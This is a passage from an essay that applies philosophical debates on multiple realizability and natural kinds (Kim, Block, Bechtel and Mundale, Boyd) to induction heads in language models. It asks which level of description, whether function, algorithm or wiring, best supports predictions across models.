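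The milder view fits transformers. The weights and the input determine every output, but we can establish without looking at the weights that a model copies repeated text. This doesn't explain why models with different weights should behave alike, and Kim's challenge is to give a reason to expect that they will.

Block argues that natural selection, learning and deliberate design can all push different systems toward the same function, and that the laws of nature limit how anything can perform it. Block calls this limit the Disney Principle, because teacups can think and talk in Disney films but not in the real world. Selection or design alone tends to produce only shallow similarities. For example, pens generally don't dissolve in ink, but there is no deep science of pens. Eyes have more in common, because an eye has to let light through without scrambling the information it carries, and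 few materials allow that.

If this is right, some properties should carry over between realizers and others shouldn't. Block's best example of one that does is the psychologist Roger Shepard's finding that the chance of an animal or person treating a new stimulus like a familiar one falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between the two. This holds for pigeons seeing colors and people hearing Morse code, and any well-designed learner would probably show the same pattern. Block contrasts this with the discovery in the Second World War that pilots in unpressurized planes felt pain from old dental work done without local anesthetic. This seems to be an accident of how human pain works, so we shouldn't expect it in creatures whose pains work differently.

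Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on which property we want to predict. He illustrates the second point with an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Suppose the cutoff date for "grue" is 2000, and an "emerire" is an emerald if someone discovered it before then and a sapphire otherwise. "All emeralds are grue" is a bad generalization, but "all emerires are grue" is arguably a good one. Projectibility therefore seems to belong to whole hypotheses rather than to single predicates. So when we ask whether "induction head" is projectible, we have to say which property of induction heads we want to predict.

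A simple calculation makes the difference between Kim and Block clearer. Let $s$ be the probability that jadeite and nephrite are green equally often because they share whatever determines their color. Otherwise, the two rates are unrelated. If we treat every possible rate as equally likely at the start, and then see $n$ samples of jadeite that are all green, the chance that the next piece of nephrite is green is

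$$s\,\frac{n+1}{n+2} + (1-s)\,\frac{1}{2}$$

After 20 green samples, the result is 50 percent if $s = 0$, which is Kim's case, 73 percent if $s = 0.5$, and 91 percent if $s = 0.9$. More jadeite hardly helps, because the result can never exceed $(1+s)/2$. Testing nephrite would be much more useful. If $s$ starts at 0.5, a single piece of nephrite that isn't green lowers it to about 0.08, and a green one raises it to about 0.66.

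The same is true of induction heads. We would learn little about pointer arithmetic from studying another hundred models that all use K-composition, but a lot from one confirmed pointer head. We can also expect $s$ to be high for some properties of induction heads and close to zero for others.

### Choosing the grain

Another reply to Putnam and Fodor is that mental states may only seem to have different realizers. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that philosophers have compared mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Humans and octopuses both get hungry, if hunger means whatever makes an animal look for food. But they look for different foods in different ways, so at a finer grain their hunger differs too. Neuroscientists also often compare brains coarsely. When Korbinian Brodmann mapped the cortex in the early 20th century, he drew on 55 species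 and gave corresponding areas the same numbers. Bechtel and Mundale think functions and brain areas will usually match one to one if we compare both at the same grain.

The repeated random block is a coarse test of induction behavior, and the toy K and Q heads both pass it. But when A has occurred several times, the Q head's attention is more diffuse than the K head's. A finer test might therefore show that two apparent realizers of one function have slightly different functions.

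However, it doesn't follow that every difference in mechanism corresponds to a difference in behavior. On X A B Y A, the two toy heads put exactly the same attention on B, so a finer measurement wouldn't separate them. It is also unclear what "the same grain" means when mechanism is counted in heads and behavior is measured in nats, since no rule converts one to the other.

Bechtel and Mundale argue, more usefully, that whether two things count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. The difference between the two routes doesn't matter for predicting whether a model will repeat a phone number correctly, but it does matter for stopping the model from repeating it by editing its attention keys.

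*Testing Multiple Realizability* argues that Bechtel and Mundale rely on the wrong evidence. Similar brain areas in related species are often homologous (inherited from a common ancestor), so it is no surprise that they work in the same way. Traits that evolved separately are a better test of whether one function can have several realizers.

Similarities in language models can come from shared ancestry or from something like separate evolution. Two fine-tuned versions of one model share an ancestor, and so do the induction heads in a model enlarged by duplicating its layers. If these heads work the same way, copying explains it. Models trained from different random weights are closer to separate evolution, although they often share an architecture and much of their training text. Comparisons between training runs, such as those by Musat and colleagues, are therefore more relevant here than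 comparisons of circuits within one model.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists Polger and the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, along with Bechtel and Mundale, among those who doubt that multiple realization is widespread. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro propose a stricter test of which differences count. Two things realize a function differently only if they differ in the features by which they perform it. In Shapiro's earlier example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one don't remove corks in different ways, but two corkscrews with different arrangements of levers might. The test also excludes differences in mechanism that only produce a difference in what the two things do.

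A difference in head numbering clearly fails this test, because numbering plays no part in copying. The two routes pass because they differ in how they find B. GPT-2 small's L5H1 and L5H5 probably fail, because they do somewhat different jobs. One specializes in long matches and the other in short ones, and the difference between the heads explains why their jobs differ.

The philosopher Richard Boyd took a more permissive view, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism, and members can lack a few of the properties. Induction heads seem to be such a kind. They attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, raise its logit, form early in training and usually depend on previous-token heads. If one mechanism explains why these properties occur together, finding some of them in a head is a reason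 to expect the others.

Boyd's account tells us to split a category when its members depend on different mechanisms. But as Carl Craver points out in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009), we can describe a mechanism in more or less detail, and where it begins and ends depends partly on what we want to explain. A previous-token head and a short convolution are the same mechanism if we only care that both move a token's identity forward, but not if we want to know which weights to edit. So we can't decide how finely to divide induction heads by appealing to mechanisms alone.

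### What each level predicts

If Block is right, we can compare categories by the predictions they support. The table gives one prediction for each of three levels of description, with cases where it does and doesn't carry over to a new model or situation.

| Level | Prediction | Carries over | Breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function: predicts B after "A B … A" | Loss is lower on repeated text | All six models in Wang's comparison | One-layer transformers; some large models after a single match |
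| Algorithm: shift a token's identity, match, copy | After A is corrupted, restoring the state at B's position repairs the answer | From small transformers to Based | Mamba |
| Wiring: particular heads and position encodings | Removing one head, or changing position vectors, has a known effect | To new texts in the same model | Between models, including ones with similar induction scores |

The functional prediction generalizes most widely, but it is also the least informative. We put models in the category because they copy repeated text, so we learn little from finding that their loss falls on repeated text. Block makes a similar point about "dormitivity", the property of causing sleep. Secobarbital and diazepam both have it, but they are different chemicals and work in different ways, so we can reliably predict that a drug with this property causes sleep, but not much else about it. If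 every sleeping drug in a laboratory caused cancer, and all of them were secobarbital, we would have little reason to expect the same of diazepam.

Predictions that go beyond the definition have been less accurate. A model that copies a long block may still make little use of a single match, as Llama-3.1-8B did, or fail on much longer repeats, as Godey and Artzi's ordinary full-attention model did. In larger models, few-shot learning seems to depend mostly on heads other than induction heads.

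The prediction about the algorithm is more specific. If a model moves A's identity to B's position before it searches for a match, then restoring the state at B's position after that shift should repair the answer. It did so completely in Arora and colleagues' small transformers and in Based, which has short convolutions and presumably uses them for the shift. For this property, the algorithm therefore groups the models better than either the component or the behavior does. A category that required a previous-token head would have excluded Based, and one that required only a correct answer would have included Mamba, where restoring the state at B's position did nothing.

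That is probably the best evidence for treating the algorithm as the unit of prediction, but it comes from small two-layer models and an artificial task. The algorithm alone also isn't enough to predict where in the network the restoration will work, so an experimenter needs to know something about how the model implements it to test the prediction. In a one-layer model with smeared keys, for example, the identity of A reaches B's position only within the attention layer, so restoring the stream after that layer would be too late.

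Predictions based on a model's wiring are the most precise, but they transfer least well to other models. Freezing the five strongest induction heads does far more damage in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium, and Saldaña Ulloa found similar contrasts between models whose top heads all had high scores. Wiring is a better guide within one model, where the circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted from one set of prompts were about as accurate on another set.

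Position vectors are a mixed case. Swapping them in a particular head's keys requires a model that has position vectors in its residual stream, so instructions written for GPT-2 don't apply directly to a rotary model. Wang deleted two position-related directions and found that this disrupted induction in all six models he tested, but the deletion also caused a general breakdown, which could explain the shared result without similar wiring.

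Some of the failures might disappear if researchers measured more before making a prediction. Removing one of four identical heads barely changes the loss, while removing a model's only head ends copying. "Removing the top head prevents copying" therefore generalizes badly, but a rule that accounts for the number and strength of parallel heads could still apply to both models. Such a rule would describe wiring in general and take the details of each model as inputs.

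### Does shared training answer Kim?

Training is the counterpart of natural selection for language models. It adjusts their weights to reduce the loss, and text contains many repeated names and phrases, so different models face the same pressure to copy. On Block's view, models should therefore resemble each other most in properties that affect the loss during training.

The table largely fits this expectation. Lower loss on repeats is close to what training selects for. The effects of removing a head or swapping position vectors are not, because models don't normally undergo either change during training. These effects are like the pilots' toothaches, which appeared only under conditions absent from human evolution. Dropout is a partial exception, since it trains a model to cope with missing parts. If Block is right, the effects of ablation should vary less between models trained with heavy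 dropout of whole heads than between models trained without it. This would be easy to test in small models.

Training pressure explains similar behavior more readily than similar mechanisms, as Block's comparison with pens suggests. Explaining similar mechanisms also requires constraints, and two of these help explain why small transformers so often learn the same algorithm. The limit on a single layer largely forces standard transformers to use at least two, and K-composition has a slight advantage at the start of training in Gibson and colleagues' simplified model.

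But if training leads every model to the same algorithm, this doesn't answer Kim, because he objects to generalizing across causally different realizers and these wouldn't be causally different. His argument applies only if some models use another algorithm, and in that case shared training supports generalizing only about the properties it selected for.

Gibson and colleagues' models, trained on 94 Markov chains, show how easily the second kind of generalization can fail. With identical training data, some formed an induction head and others relied on recognizing the chains. Both types should succeed on familiar chains, but only models with an induction head should succeed on a new one. Anyone who had studied only those models and generalized to all models with the same training would have wrongly predicted success on new chains, much as Kim warns.

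Shared training also leaves part of Kim's argument unanswered. Block distinguishes categories that support predictions from categories that have causal powers. Pens share properties because they were designed to, so we can predict things about the next pen, but it doesn't follow that being a pen causes anything. Similarly, the label "induction head" could support predictions even if the causal explanation in each model refers only to that model's circuit. This may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know what to expect from a new model, but it matters more to one who wants to change the model.

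Block also distinguishes a science of every possible perceiver, which he doubts we will have, from a science of the perceivers that evolution produced. A comparable theory of induction would cover networks that learned to copy by training on text, but not necessarily every transformer someone could build by hand.

### Is "shift, match, copy" one kind?

"Shift, match, copy" might just be a longer way to say "predict what came next last time". Any system that predicts B has to use the earlier A somehow, get from A to B, and produce B. If the phrase means no more than that, it applies to every model with induction behavior and supports no predictions beyond those the function supports.

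The phrase "shift, match and copy" is too loose if it leaves out the order of the steps and what the model shifts. It then covers both routes, because pointer arithmetic also matches the current A with the earlier one, shifts the position by one, and then copies. Someone using the loose phrase couldn't say whether restoring B's position should repair a damaged answer.

In the stricter version, the model moves token identities forward by one position and only then compares them with the current token. A model could copy perfectly without doing this. Pointer arithmetic doesn't move token identities this way, and neither would a model that kept a table of how often each pair of tokens had occurred. Concept heads probably don't either, because the distance between the end of one word and the end of the next varies. The stricter version is therefore a claim about how a model works, which an experiment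 could refute.

Mamba is harder to classify. It moves the identity of A forward, but to the key that follows B, and it moves B's identity there too before storing the pair in memory. It seems better to treat Mamba's usual solution as a related but different algorithm. If we counted it as the same algorithm by allowing a shift of two positions for A and one for B, we could no longer use the category to predict that restoring B's position repairs the answer, which was the best reason for having the category.

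Kim's question comes up again one level down. Previous-token heads, smeared keys and short convolutions are different ways to perform the shift, so "shift" is itself multiply realized. Block notes that this is common. Some findings should carry over between these components. If an experimenter swaps the previous-token information at B's position with that at Y's position, the later head should copy Y whichever component performs the shift. Other findings won't carry over. For example, smeared keys are prone to interference between neighboring tokens, which a previous-token head can avoid. "Shift, match, copy" therefore works as one kind for predicting what a swap does, but less well for predicting this interference.

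### Three positions

We can now compare three answers to the question of which unit supports prediction.

One answer is that the unit is the mechanism, down to the particular heads and connections. Kim's argument supports this, and only a description at this level has predicted how much an ablation will damage copying. The main objection is that mechanisms can be almost endlessly specific. If every training run produced its own arrangement of heads, a finding about one model would never apply to another. Kim accepts that structure types could be too narrow to be worth studying, and says it is only by good fortune that humans are similar enough for human psychology to be possible. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads in the middle layers differ considerably between runs, which suggests that language models may not be similar enough at this level for findings to carry over.

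A second answer is that the unit is the function. Fodor's argument supports this, and the category includes transformers, Mamba and models with a separate copying output, whatever happens inside them. Models can also be classified this way without examining their weights. But so far, knowing that a model has the function has mainly allowed researchers to predict the copying that defines it. Advocates of this answer need examples like Shepard's curve: regularities in how models copy that aren't part of the definition and that hold across different algorithms. One candidate is the rate at which confidence in B grows with each repetition, because any good predictor should weigh this evidence in a similar way. It is an open question whether this rate is similar in models with different copying mechanisms.

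The third answer is that the unit is an algorithm, more general than any one circuit but more specific than the task. This view fits the standard that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where an explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own, not only its outputs. In Arora and colleagues' results for Based and Mamba, the intermediate steps allowed a better prediction than either the components or the task score.

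The main objection is that someone has to choose how abstract the algorithm should be. A researcher who can redefine "shift" after each experiment can make it fit any model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard reduces this freedom by requiring the explanation's states to match the model's at each layer. Taken literally, though, this requirement could count two models as different just because they run the same algorithm at different depths, which would lose the generality that made algorithms attractive.

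*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption behind all three answers, that a network has one correct division into parts. It argues that the most important level depends on whether a researcher wants to control outputs, understand generalization or detect deception, and that explanations at several levels can coexist. This agrees with Block's view that kinds are relative, and the table supports it, because each level supports a prediction that the others don't.

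Researchers choose what to predict, but an experiment can then test which categories predict it best. Suppose a researcher has 30 models with a mix of known algorithms and wants to predict what each will copy after a particular swap of internal states. The researcher could use 20 of the models to predict the results for the other 10, first using only their copying scores, then adding their algorithms, and then adding details of their wiring. If the algorithms improve the predictions and the wiring adds little, the algorithm is the right unit for that property. The comparison would need to include some models that use pointer arithmetic or another alternative to K-composition, because testing only K-composition models would be like testing a law about jade on jadeite alone.
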